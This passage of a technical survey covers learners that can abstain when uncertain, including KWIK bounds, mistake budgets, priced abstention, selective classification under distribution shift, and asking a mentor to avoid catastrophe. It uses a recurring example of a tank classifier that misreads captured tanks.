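D√d / (1 − discount factor)².

The discount factor sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with a reward now. At 0.99, the denominator multiplies the loss by 10,000. Even with only 100 features, D would have to be about one millionth for this expression to equal 0.1.

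Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In tasks that last H steps, the number of attempts an agent needs can grow exponentially with H if the approximation error is of order √(H/d) or more. Their result holds even if the environment is deterministic and the agent already knows where every action leads, and only the rewards are unknown.

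The threshold comes from the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit into d dimensions. With two possible actions at each step, there are 2ᴴ sequences of actions, and all but one may lead to no reward. Lattimore and colleagues use a lemma which states that k nearly perpendicular vectors fit into d dimensions if d is at least 8 log(k)/D². The logarithm of 2ᴴ is proportional to H, so the smallest D that allows every sequence its own vector is proportional to √(H/d). For H = 20 and D = 0.1, about 11,100 features are enough to give each of more than a million sequences its own vector, and the features then do almost nothing to narrow the search.

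Du and colleagues stress that almost every way of choosing the features makes their construction hard. They also prove an exponential lower bound for agents that represent the policy directly. Even if the class contains a linear policy that predicts the best action perfectly, with a clear margin over the alternatives, the agent may need exponentially many attempts to find it.

They also raise a practical doubt about the KWIK approach. An earlier reinforcement learning algorithm with good guarantees relies on a KWIK learner as a component, but in general nobody knows how to build one. Szita and Szepesvári's result also depends on a KWIK learner, and for many classes no efficient agnostic KWIK learner exists at the accuracy a designer would want.

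### Average errors instead of worst-case errors

Much of this difficulty comes from judging a learner on every input. Lattimore and colleagues compare their setting with ordinary supervised learning, where training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under reasonable conditions, least squares with d features then has an average squared error of order d/n + D² after n examples. The first term vanishes as n grows, and the second has no factor of d.

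The target that is 1 on one of 22,000 vectors and 0 elsewhere shows the difference. If all the vectors are equally common, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of only 1/22,000. But its prediction for the exceptional vector is off by 1, and a KWIK adversary can present that vector at any time.

In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) use average errors to train agents whose models can't represent the true environment. Earlier methods guaranteed good control only if the real system belonged to the class of models. In each round, Ross and Bagnell's method collects data from both a fixed exploration distribution and the agent's current policy, updates the model, and uses it to compute a new policy. Any online learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero can update the model.

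Including data from the agent's own policy addresses a weakness of fitting a model only once. A policy that performs well in an inaccurate model tends to lead the agent to the places where the model is too optimistic. The agent's observations there enter the training data, and the next model is fit to data that includes them.

The resulting policy is close to optimal if some model in the class has low error on the training data and the exploration distribution is good. Ross and Bagnell apply the method to a difficult helicopter control problem.

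Their condition on the model is easier to satisfy than a small D, since a model may be badly wrong in places that contribute little to the average. The condition on exploration limits the harm from these errors. Suppose the agent explores the 22,000 vectors uniformly, while the best policy always goes to the exceptional one. The best policy then visits that vector 22,000 times as often as the agent does when exploring, and an average squared error of 1/22,000 becomes an error of 1 along its route. The agent therefore has to explore the places where good policies go reasonably often, so the designer must know something about good behaviour in advance, for example from a human pilot's flights.

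Other reinforcement learning methods also tolerate models or policies that are very wrong in a few places. In *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Yang describe earlier results in which agents that learn a policy directly remain reliable despite large approximation errors, as long as those errors satisfy a local bound.

Ross and Bagnell's method never outputs ⊥. It produces a policy that performs well overall, and the agent follows it in every state without indicating where the model is likely to be wrong. For the tank classifier, the tank-type hypothesis would be 99.9% accurate under an average guarantee, while D would be 1 under a worst-case guarantee because of the captured tanks. Neither measure identifies which pictures the learner should ask about.

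## Yes-or-no concepts with exceptions: mistake budgets and priced abstention

A single exception to a yes-or-no concept makes the approximation error D equal to 1, so D is the same whether a hypothesis is wrong about one input or all of them. A more useful measure is the number of inputs on which the best hypothesis differs from the target. Zhang and Chaudhuri study learners whose class H may not contain the target, and they assume that this number is at most l. They also give the learner a mistake budget k, the number of wrong predictions it may make over a whole run, which is zero in KWIK.

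### Why the budget must cover the exceptions

Suppose H contains a single hypothesis, which answers "yes" to every input, and the target may be "no" on up to l inputs. The environment presents a new input each round and chooses labels as follows:

- If the learner predicts "yes", the correct label is "no", and this input is one of the exceptions.
- If the learner predicts "no" or answers ⊥, the correct label is "yes".

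Every prediction is then wrong, so a learner with a budget of k mistakes can make at most k predictions. The environment uses at most one exception per prediction. If k is less than l, the environment always has an exception left, and the learner must answer ⊥ on all other inputs for as long as new ones arrive. As before, the environment can fix the target in advance if the learner is deterministic.

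If k equals l, the difficulty disappears. The learner can answer "yes" every time, and it will be wrong at most l times.

A KWIK learner that must allow for even one exception therefore cannot guarantee both zero mistakes and a finite number of ⊥ answers. Showing the learner the correct label after every round doesn't help, and neither does adding hypotheses to the class, which only gives the environment more targets to choose from. The argument requires an unlimited supply of different inputs. If there were only N, the learner could answer ⊥ on N − k of them and then rely on the labels it had collected.

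Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that randomizing doesn't avoid the problem. Take l = 2 and k = 1, and suppose the environment can see the probability of each response but not the response itself before choosing the label. It makes an input an exception whenever the learner would say "yes" with probability above 1/2. Two such inputs would bring the expected number of mistakes above 1, so a learner that stays within its budget allows this at most once. In every other round, it puts at least half of its probability on "no" or ⊥. The correct answer in those rounds is "yes", so nearly all of that probability must go to ⊥ to avoid mistakes. Over a million rounds, the learner answers ⊥ almost 500,000 times on average.

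### Enumeration with an allowance for exceptions

For a finite class, a small change to the enumeration algorithm is enough when k equals l. The learner deletes a hypothesis after labels have contradicted it l + 1 times, rather than once. As before, it predicts when all the remaining hypotheses agree and answers ⊥ when they don't.

The best hypothesis is wrong about at most l inputs, so the learner never deletes it. A unanimous prediction is wrong only if the best hypothesis is wrong, so the learner makes at most l mistakes. Each ⊥ adds an error to at least one remaining hypothesis. The best hypothesis can make at most l errors and each of the others at most l + 1, so the learner answers ⊥ at most (l + 1)|H| − 1 times. When l is zero, this is the usual limit of |H| − 1.

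This learner needs labels only after it answers ⊥, as in the original protocol. In the tank example, suppose a run of a million pictures contains 1,000 captured tanks. With l = 1,000 and two hypotheses, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes and answers ⊥ at most 2,001 times. It also avoids a failure described earlier, in which a single picture of a captured tank made the learner discard the tank-type hypothesis and classify by brightness.

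But it may mislabel every captured tank, and l has to grow with the length of the run. Ten million pictures would contain about 10,000 captured tanks, so the designer would have to accept up to 10,000 mistakes. l would also have to count repeated inputs, because a learner that sees no labels after its predictions could mislabel the same picture of a captured tank all 50 times it appeared.

The designer also has to choose l in advance. If l is too low, the learner may delete the best hypothesis, just as a learner with too small a D can.

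### Trading mistakes for fewer ⊥ answers

A mistake budget can help even when the target belongs to the class. Sayedi and colleagues use a puzzle about dropping eggs to show how much allowing a few mistakes can reduce the number of "don't know" answers.

Someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a 100-story building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg, they would have to try every floor from the bottom up, which could take 100 drops. With two, they can drop the first egg from every tenth floor until it breaks, then use the second to test the floors in between. This takes at most 19 drops, and choosing the floors better reduces this to 14.

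A learner that may make one mistake can take a similar risk. For each input, it counts how many of the remaining hypotheses give each label:

1. If fewer than √|H| hypotheses are in the minority, it predicts the majority's label. If this is wrong, only the minority remains, and ordinary enumeration needs fewer than √|H| further ⊥ answers.
2. If at least √|H| hypotheses are in the minority, it answers ⊥. Either label then removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so this can happen at most √|H| times.

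The total is at most 2√|H|, and adjusting the threshold as the version space shrinks lowers it to about √(2|H|). With a budget of k mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues need at most

(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1))

uses of ⊥. Each mistake in the budget works like an extra egg.

The following table applies this to a class of 1,048,576 thresholds. The last column gives the exact worst case for the best deterministic learner, using a formula Zhang and Chaudhuri later proved.

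| Mistakes allowed | General limit on ⊥ | Exact worst case for thresholds, counting mistakes and ⊥ together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 304 | 184 |
| 3 | 128 | 71 |
| 4 | 80 | 42 |

The first mistake saves more than a million ⊥ answers, and later ones save far fewer.

The general algorithm counts hypotheses, which takes too long for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues give faster methods for particular classes, including rules of the form "A or C or D". In a version of the bar example, a fight breaks out whenever at least one of several unknown troublemakers is present. The learner keeps a list of patrons whose status is unknown. If a known troublemaker is present, it predicts a fight, and if everyone present is known to be harmless, it predicts none. Otherwise, it predicts a fight if at least two patrons from the list are present and answers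 ⊥ if only one is.

When the learner wrongly predicts a fight, it learns that at least two more patrons are harmless, and each ⊥ answer settles the status of one. So with n patrons and M mistakes, the learner answers ⊥ at most n − 2M times. For 20 patrons, mistakes and ⊥ answers together never exceed 20, whereas a KWIK learner may have to answer ⊥ at least 1,023 times.

These reductions depend on showing the learner the correct label after every round. In the original protocol, it wouldn't be told when it had made one of its allowed mistakes.

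### The extended Littlestone dimension

The limit (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) depends only on the size of the class, but some classes of the same size are much easier to learn than others. Zhang and Chaudhuri's extended Littlestone dimension, written here as E(H, k), is the exact total number of mistakes and ⊥ answers that the environment can force from the best deterministic learner for H with a budget of k mistakes. With a budget of zero, it equals the dimension K(H) described earlier.

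For a finite class with more than one hypothesis and a budget of at least one mistake,

E(H, k) = 1 + max min{E(H₁, k − 1), E(H₂, k)}.

The environment chooses an input on which the hypotheses disagree, and it chooses which label to give if the learner answers ⊥. H₂ is the set of hypotheses that agree with that label, and H₁ is the set that disagrees with it. If the learner answers ⊥, the environment gives the chosen label, leaving H₂ and the full budget. If the learner predicts the chosen label, the environment gives the opposite one, leaving H₁ and a budget of k − 1. The learner picks the response that leads to the smaller number, which explains the minimum, and the environment picks the input and label that make this number as large as possible. (The learner could also predict the opposite label, but that is never better than answering ⊥.)

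The optimal algorithm does this calculation for each input on which its remaining hypotheses disagree. The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the worst-case number of mistakes for a learner that never abstains. Once the budget reaches that dimension, E(H, k) equals it, and a larger budget does not reduce E(H, k) further.

The definition also covers targets outside the class. Let Hˡ be the class of all functions that differ from some member of H on at most l inputs. If the target has at most l exceptions, it belongs to Hˡ, so the learner can run the optimal algorithm on this larger class. For a finite H and a budget k of at least l, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that mistakes and ⊥ answers together number at most

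e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)),

where e is about 2.718. For a class of 1,048,576 hypotheses and up to three exceptions, the limits are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on mistakes and ⊥ together |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | None |
| 3 | 11.4 million |
| 4 | 13,900 |
| 5 | 1,660 |
| 6 | 609 |

The first three mistakes in the budget allow for the exceptions, and the rest reduce the number of ⊥ answers, much as allowed mistakes did when the target belonged to the class.

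An infinite class can require a larger budget. Consider the class of all rules that answer "yes" except on at most d inputs, which has Littlestone dimension d. If the target can differ from one of these rules on l further inputs, it can be any function that answers "no" on at most l + d inputs. This is the single-hypothesis problem again with l + d exceptions, so no budget below l + d is enough. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that a budget of at least l + d does suffice for every class of Littlestone dimension d, with a limit of

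(k + 1)e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−d))

on mistakes and ⊥ together. For d = 1 and l = 3, this is about 110,000 with a budget of four mistakes and 329 with a budget of eight. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no finite budget works for them, with or without exceptions.

In one sense, these results still assume realizability, because the guarantee now requires the target to belong to the larger class Hˡ. They show that, to learn this class, the learner must be allowed to make at least as many mistakes as there can be exceptions.

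### Hypotheses that can abstain

A learner could avoid this by treating exceptions, however many there were, as inputs to abstain on. Gangrade and colleagues, whose trade-off between mistakes and abstentions appeared earlier, take this approach. Each classifier in their class may abstain on some inputs by answering ⊥, and one answers ⊥ on every input.

For the tank example, the class might contain four classifiers. One labels every picture by tank type and another labels every picture by brightness. The third goes by tank type but answers ⊥ on captured tanks, and the fourth always answers ⊥. For each picture, the learner does the following:

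1. It collects the responses of all classifiers that it hasn't yet seen make a mistake.
2. If these responses are all the same, it gives that response.
3. Otherwise, with a small probability p, it answers ⊥, observes the label, and deletes every classifier that predicted the wrong one.
4. In the remaining cases, it gives one of the predictions it collected.

Each time a classifier makes a mistake, it has a chance p of being deleted, so it makes about 1/p mistakes on average before it is deleted. With p = 1%, the two fallible classifiers cause at most about 200 mistakes on average. The learner then labels ordinary tanks by type and answers ⊥ on captured ones, but it also answers ⊥ unnecessarily on about 10,000 of every million pictures.

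This works only because the designer included the third classifier, which can recognize a captured tank. Without it, the learner would eventually delete the first two classifiers and then answer ⊥ on every picture. The tank-type classifier is right 99.9% of the time, but the learner deletes it after one observed mistake. The class no longer has to contain the target, but to be useful it must contain a classifier that abstains wherever it would otherwise be wrong and answers on most other inputs.

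*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) and *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) find a similar trade-off when an adversary adds inputs to a random stream, but both require the target to belong to the class. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* extends a similar problem to noisy labels, but only for thresholds. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), a hypothesis can allow several labels for the same input, so it could leave the label of a captured tank open. Depending on the class, the number of mistakes over N rounds is then constant, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N.

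### Putting a price on ⊥

A designer who can't limit the number of exceptions can instead give each ⊥ a fixed penalty c, with a penalty of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. Guessing at random incurs an average penalty of 1/2 per round, so ⊥ is worth using only if c is below 1/2. The usual aim is again low regret compared with the best expert, and no expert has to be right about every label.

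Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, give a simple learner of this kind. It assigns each of N experts a weight that shrinks whenever the expert is wrong. It answers ⊥ with probability equal to twice the minority label's share of the weight, and otherwise predicts the majority label. It therefore always predicts when all the weight is on one label, and always answers ⊥ when the weight is evenly split.

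Suppose 70% of the weight is on "yes" and c is 0.25. The learner answers ⊥ with probability 0.6 and predicts "yes" with probability 0.4. The table compares its expected loss with that of a learner that can't abstain and follows an expert chosen at random according to the weights.

| Correct label | Expected cost without ⊥ | Expected cost with ⊥ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| No | 0.70 | 0.55 |

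The option to abstain saves 0.15 whichever label is correct. The saving is largest when the experts are evenly divided, which is also when a learner without this option has the most trouble. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that these savings cover almost the whole cost of finding out which expert is best. The expected regret is at most

ln N / (2(1 − 2c)),

however long the run lasts. For 100 experts, this is 4.6 when c is 0.25 and 115 when c is 0.49. The standard limit without abstention is about 1,500 for a run of a million rounds, and it keeps growing with the length of the run. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) adds limits on regret that hold with high probability and not just on average.

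The learner in this method sees the correct label even after ⊥. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, study the opposite of KWIK's feedback rule, in which the learner sees the label only if it predicts. This suits a voice assistant that tells a user it didn't understand the question and so never finds out whether its best guess was right. Each of their K experts combines a predictor with a rule for when to abstain. The regret against the best such pair is at most

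√(2(c² + 1)T ln K)

over T rounds, or about 3,100 for 100 experts, a million rounds and c = 0.25. Neu and Zhivotovskiy consider it unclear whether a refinement of this method could match their own limit.

Priced abstention handles the captured tanks more sensibly than a rule that deletes any classifier after one mistake. An expert that always classifies by tank type incurs a penalty of only 0.001 per picture, so the learner can keep relying on that expert but will also keep repeating its mistakes.

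### How low regret can include a catastrophe

The abstention penalty c determines how much risk is acceptable. If the probability of a wrong prediction were known, the learner would minimize its expected penalty by predicting whenever that probability was below c. At c = 0.25, it would predict whenever the chance of error was below one in four. If a mistake is a million times worse than asking a person, c should be one millionth.

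Changing the price c doesn't make Neu and Zhivotovskiy's learner cautious enough. The probability that it answers ⊥ depends on the experts' weights and not directly on c. When the weight is split 70 to 30, it still predicts with probability 0.4, even if a mistake would be catastrophic. A KWIK learner would answer ⊥ because the remaining hypotheses disagree. With 100 experts and c at one millionth, the limit on regret is 2.3, where one unit is the loss from one catastrophe. This is a serious loss even though 2.3 is tiny compared with a million rounds. The limit also leaves out any catastrophes that the best expert would cause.

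Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to the usual goal of shrinking average regret towards zero, because it allows any number of mistakes, however severe, if they become rare enough. Their agent can ask a mentor for help, and they measure its success by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of its chances in each round. If the risk is 4.6 in a million per round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds is only about 1%.

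They therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. In general, this is impossible without constant supervision. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, any agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause one in the worst case.

Plaut and colleagues do give an algorithm that meets the goal under further conditions. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has finite Littlestone dimension. (Their alternative condition allows more classes but restricts the inputs.) The agent also needs local generalization, the earlier assumption that lessons carry over to similar situations. On input x, replacing the mentor's action with the mentor's action for another input x′ may change the level of safety by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

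The first condition is realizability again, applied to the mentor's behaviour. The second rules out isolated exceptions that look like ordinary cases. Suppose a captured tank differs from an ordinary one only by a small painted marking, and mistaking one for the other would be catastrophic. Then L must be very large unless the inputs represent the two pictures as far apart.

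## Assumptions about the inputs in place of a correct hypothesis

KWIK lets the environment choose every input, and many of the lower bounds discussed so far depend on this freedom. Local generalization limits it by restricting how inputs relate to each other. Other researchers assume that some or all of the inputs come from a fixed distribution. These assumptions can greatly reduce the number of abstentions, but most of the resulting guarantees still require the target to belong to the class.

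### A fixed distribution and a unanimous answer

In selective classification, a learner trains on a batch of labeled examples and then either classifies each new input or abstains. It receives no more labels after training, even for inputs on which it abstains. The training examples and the new inputs come independently from one unknown distribution, as in PAC learning.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyzes a version of enumeration for this setting. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all its training examples and predicts only when these hypotheses agree. Like enumeration, it never makes a mistake if the target is in the class. No other rule with this guarantee can predict on more inputs.

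For a finite class and m training examples, the learner abstains on at most this share of new inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ:

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The bar with 20 patrons has 380 hypotheses. After 10,000 evenings, the owner can be 95% confident that the learner will abstain on at most 2.7% of future evenings, if the groups of patrons keep coming from the same distribution.

A learner that never abstained and used any hypothesis that fits the 10,000 evenings would, with the same confidence, be wrong on at most 0.09% of future evenings. This limit holds whatever rule generates the fights, even if no hypothesis in the class is correct, because a hypothesis that is wrong more often would very probably have contradicted at least one training example. The fixed distribution is therefore enough to make errors rare, but only realizability rules them out.

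A fixed distribution also helps with some infinite classes. For thresholds on the real line, a KWIK learner has no finite bound on how often it says "I don't know", because the environment can keep choosing inputs close to the true threshold. In selective classification, the thresholds that fit the labels disagree only between the nearest labeled points on either side of the true threshold. After m examples, on average at most 2/(m + 1) of new inputs fall in this gap, or about 0.2% when m is 1,000.

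For linear classifiers, how often the learner abstains depends on the distribution of the inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe inputs spread along two arcs that curve towards each other, with one label on each arc. However many examples the learner has seen, some line fits them all but separates a new point from the examples on its own arc, so the learner abstains on every new input. If the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions, the share of abstentions shrinks as the training set grows. The rule is easy to compute for linear classifiers. The learner adds the new input to the training set with each label in turn and abstains if both resulting sets are linearly separable.

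### Agreeing with the best hypothesis

When no hypothesis is correct, the training examples may contradict all of them, and the unanimity rule has nothing left to work with. In 2011, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, relaxed the rule. The learner finds the lowest training error that any hypothesis achieves and keeps every hypothesis whose training error exceeds it by no more than

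4√(2(d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m).

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 3 for straight-line classifiers in the plane. As before, the learner predicts only when all its remaining hypotheses agree.

With probability at least 1 − δ, these hypotheses include the one with the lowest true error in the class. Every prediction then matches that hypothesis's prediction, which may still be wrong.

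The tank classifier's two hypotheses, tank type and brightness, form a class with d = 1. Suppose 90% of 10,000 training pictures show Soviet tanks in bright light or US tanks in the dark. The tank-type hypothesis misclassifies 0.1% of the pictures, because of captured tanks, and the brightness hypothesis misclassifies roughly 10%. For δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 23 percentage points, so the learner keeps both hypotheses.

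| New picture | Tank-type hypothesis | Brightness hypothesis | Learner's response | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tank, bright | US | Soviet | ⊥ | US |
| Soviet tank, bright | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
| Soviet tank, bright, captured by the US | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | US |

The last answer satisfies the guarantee, since the best hypothesis also outputs "Soviet". More training pictures wouldn't correct the answer. With a million pictures, the allowance falls below 3 percentage points and the learner discards the brightness hypothesis. It then never abstains, and it mislabels every captured tank.

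El-Yaniv and Wiener also give a way to apply the rule without listing hypotheses. The learner finds its best fit to the training data, then refits for each new input, forcing the opposite of the label the first fit predicts. If the training error hardly rises, the data don't determine the label, so the learner abstains. They tested an approximate version on six medical datasets, with linear classifiers trained on 100 examples at a time. For the same share of inputs answered, it made fewer errors on five datasets than the usual method of abstaining near the classifier's boundary. On the sixth, the two methods were indistinguishable.

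### Test inputs from anywhere

If new inputs stop resembling the training examples, the unanimity rule still makes no mistakes as long as the target is in the class, but it may abstain on almost all of them. The relaxed rule will very probably still agree with the hypothesis that was best on the training distribution, but that hypothesis may do badly on the new inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system trained to find abnormalities in lung scans from before 2019, which may miss signs of COVID-19. They allow the test inputs to be arbitrary, but the learner must see a whole batch of them, without labels, before it decides which to answer.

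An adversary who finds a single error can repeat it thousands of times. A learner has to see the whole batch, rather than judge inputs one at a time, to notice that many test inputs fall in a region that the training examples leave unsettled.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when labels are free of noise:

1. It trains a classifier h on the labeled examples.
2. It looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
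3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, it abstains wherever they disagree, and repeats step 2 with the inputs that remain.
4. Otherwise it stops and uses h to answer the remaining inputs.

Each repetition removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε repetitions. If h were still wrong about more than a fraction ε of the batch at the end, the target would be a classifier that agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on those inputs, so the algorithm would have continued. This step requires the target to be in the class.

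No learner is guaranteed to answer most of the test batch, since all of it may be unfamiliar. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore limit how often the learner abstains on inputs from the training distribution. Suppose d = 1 and the learner has 10,000 training examples. An adversary starts with 10,000 test inputs from the training distribution and replaces as many as it likes. With 95% confidence, the learner makes at most about 540 errors on the whole batch and abstains on at most about 540 of the inputs that the adversary left alone. These numbers are much higher than in ordinary supervised learning because the error rate shrinks like √(d/n) rather than d/n, where n is the number of examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable.

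They also consider targets outside the class. The designer must know a number η such that one hypothesis has an error rate of at most η on both the training and the test data. Even then, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on the test data and its abstention rate on ordinary data are both below √(η/8). For η = 0.1%, this bound is about 1.1%, eleven times the error rate of the best hypothesis. Rejectron comes close to the bound, but the condition on η excludes the most worrying cases. For example, if captured tanks made up half the test batch, the tank-type hypothesis would misclassify that half.

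Later work keeps some version of this condition. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) analyzes a learner relative to a hypothesis in the class that may err on both the training and test data. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that abstaining on individual inputs and rejecting the whole test set are equivalent problems for learners that must succeed with any training distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies selective prediction to agents that learn by imitation and then face changed dynamics.

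### Comparing new inputs with old ones

In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained one model to classify handwritten letters and another to tell training images from test images. The system abstained when the second model rated an image as very likely to come from the test set.

The training data contained eight lowercase letters. Half the images in one test set were capitals, and half the images in another were near-copies of images that a classifier had got wrong. With a suitable cutoff, the method made few errors on the images it classified and rarely abstained on ordinary ones. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the test set with capitals but 77% on the one with near-copies.

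Comparing images in this way doesn't depend on any hypothesis labeling the unfamiliar ones correctly, so it could in principle flag inputs that fall under a missing concept. But it isn't guaranteed to work in general. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a dense cluster of test inputs may lie so close to ordinary ones that a simple model can't separate them.

### Planted inputs in an ordinary stream

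Many systems have to respond to each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream in which some inputs come from a fixed distribution and an adversary plants the rest. The adversary can plant any number of inputs, but their labels are always correct, and the learner isn't told which inputs are planted. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but abstaining (⊥) counts only on inputs from the distribution.

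Thresholds show why this helps. Suppose the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and sees the correct label after each round. Let p be the probability that an ordinary input falls in the range where the remaining thresholds disagree. An input in this range splits it in two, and the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the more probable part. If the prediction is wrong, p falls by at least half.

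After 20 mistakes, p is below one in a million, and from then on the learner answers ⊥ throughout the range. An adversary can plant inputs there for the rest of the run, but abstentions on those inputs don't count against the learner. A million ordinary inputs would cause less than one counted abstention on average. In KWIK, where every ⊥ counts, the adversary could use the same inputs to force ⊥ without limit.

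For a general class, the learner must track more than one probability. Goel and colleagues' algorithm for this case has an error of order d² log T over T rounds. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard and colleagues combine the probabilities into a single measure of the remaining uncertainty. Their learner abstains if this measure would stay high whichever label was correct. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty if correct, so a mistake greatly reduces the uncertainty. For d = 1 and a million rounds, it makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, no more than two unnecessary abstentions.

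The expected number of errors rises sharply if the learner doesn't know the distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* shows why with a run of a million rounds, divided into 1,000 blocks. Each block has its own distribution of inputs, and only one block is genuine. The learner can't tell which, so each ⊥ has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on a genuine input. Each prediction also has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong until the learner has seen the block's single positive input, which in many blocks never appears. Whatever the learner does, its expected number of errors over T rounds is of order √T, or about 1,000 here.

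Recent work has nearly closed the gap between this lower limit and what learners can achieve, but it hasn't removed realizability:

| Work | Must the learner know the distribution? | Must the true rule be in the class? | Total error over T rounds, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, for general classes | Yes | d² |
| *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, 2025 | Yes, for the noisy case | Yes, but noise may flip labels at random | Covers only thresholds in the noisy case |
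| Yu and Blanchard, February 2026 | No | Yes | d²T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues, November 2026 | No | Yes | √(dT) |

The two 2026 results in the table hold for every class with a finite VC dimension if the adversary fixes its planted inputs in advance. If the adversary reacts to the learner, the results cover only classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. Both papers also cover learners that see a label only when they predict.

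The noisy setting in the 2025 work still assumes realizability, because a true threshold must exist even though random noise hides it. Goel and colleagues motivate their model partly with a patient whose disease lies outside the doctor's knowledge, but their theorems require some hypothesis in the class to diagnose that patient correctly.

### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

Under the local generalization assumption of Plaut and colleagues, copying the mentor's action from another input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs. An agent could rely on this assumption alone. For each input, it would find the nearest earlier input it had asked the mentor about. If that input was within distance r, the agent would copy the mentor's action. Otherwise, it would ask the mentor.

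This agent needs no class of policies. If each input is a number between 0 and 1 and r = 0.01, it asks at most 100 questions in a run of any length. But with L = 1, each copied action can add as much as 1% to the risk of catastrophe, which is far too much over a million rounds. Keeping the total added risk below 1% would require r = 10⁻⁸, and the agent might then have to ask in every round. Inputs with more dimensions make this worse, since a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 10²⁰ points in ten dimensions.

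Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the agent knows a class containing the mentor's policy. The class limits how often the agent's actions differ from the mentor's, and local generalization limits the harm from each difference. If 1,000 actions in a run differed and each added a risk of one in a million, the total added risk would be 0.1%. With both assumptions, the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

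Plaut and colleagues require either a finite Littlestone dimension, which excludes thresholds on the real line, or a finite VC dimension with "smoothed" inputs. With smoothed inputs, the adversary chooses a distribution for each input, and no region can be more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be under a uniform distribution. If σ = 0.01, a region that covers a millionth of the input space has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the next input. The adversary therefore can't keep placing inputs right next to the threshold.

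The agent doesn't need to know L, and it never observes how risky its actions were. Its guarantee is relative to the mentor, so the agent may repeat the mentor's mistakes. The guarantee also compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't account for bad actions that lead to worse situations later. The 2025 follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues addresses this by studying environments where actions can have permanent effects.

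Local generalization is a kind of realizability assumption. It requires the true risks to belong to a very large class, in which copying an action from a nearby input adds at most L times the distance between the inputs to the risk. This class can include concepts nobody thought to list, but not an exception that looks almost identical to an ordinary case.

### Which rules would notice a captured tank

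Suppose a learner has already ruled out the brightness hypothesis, and captured tanks then start to appear for the first time. Each has a small painted marking. The rules in this section would respond as follows:

| Rule | First captured tank | Later captured tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Predict when all hypotheses that fit the training data agree | Wrong | Wrong |
| Predict when all hypotheses with low training error agree | Wrong | Wrong |
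| Rejectron | Wrong | Wrong, even if they fill the test batch |
| Compare test images with training images | ⊥, if the marking is noticeable and common enough in the batch | The same, since it judges the whole batch at once |
| Learn from a stream with planted inputs, seeing every label | Wrong | The first label has shown that no hypothesis fits |
| Copy the mentor's action from a nearby input | Asks, if the marking puts the picture far from earlier ones | Copies the mentor's answer for similar pictures |

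The first three rules fail because they abstain only when hypotheses disagree, and only one hypothesis is left. If captured tanks had made up 0.1% of the inputs during training, 3,000 pictures would probably have been enough for the first rule to detect the problem.

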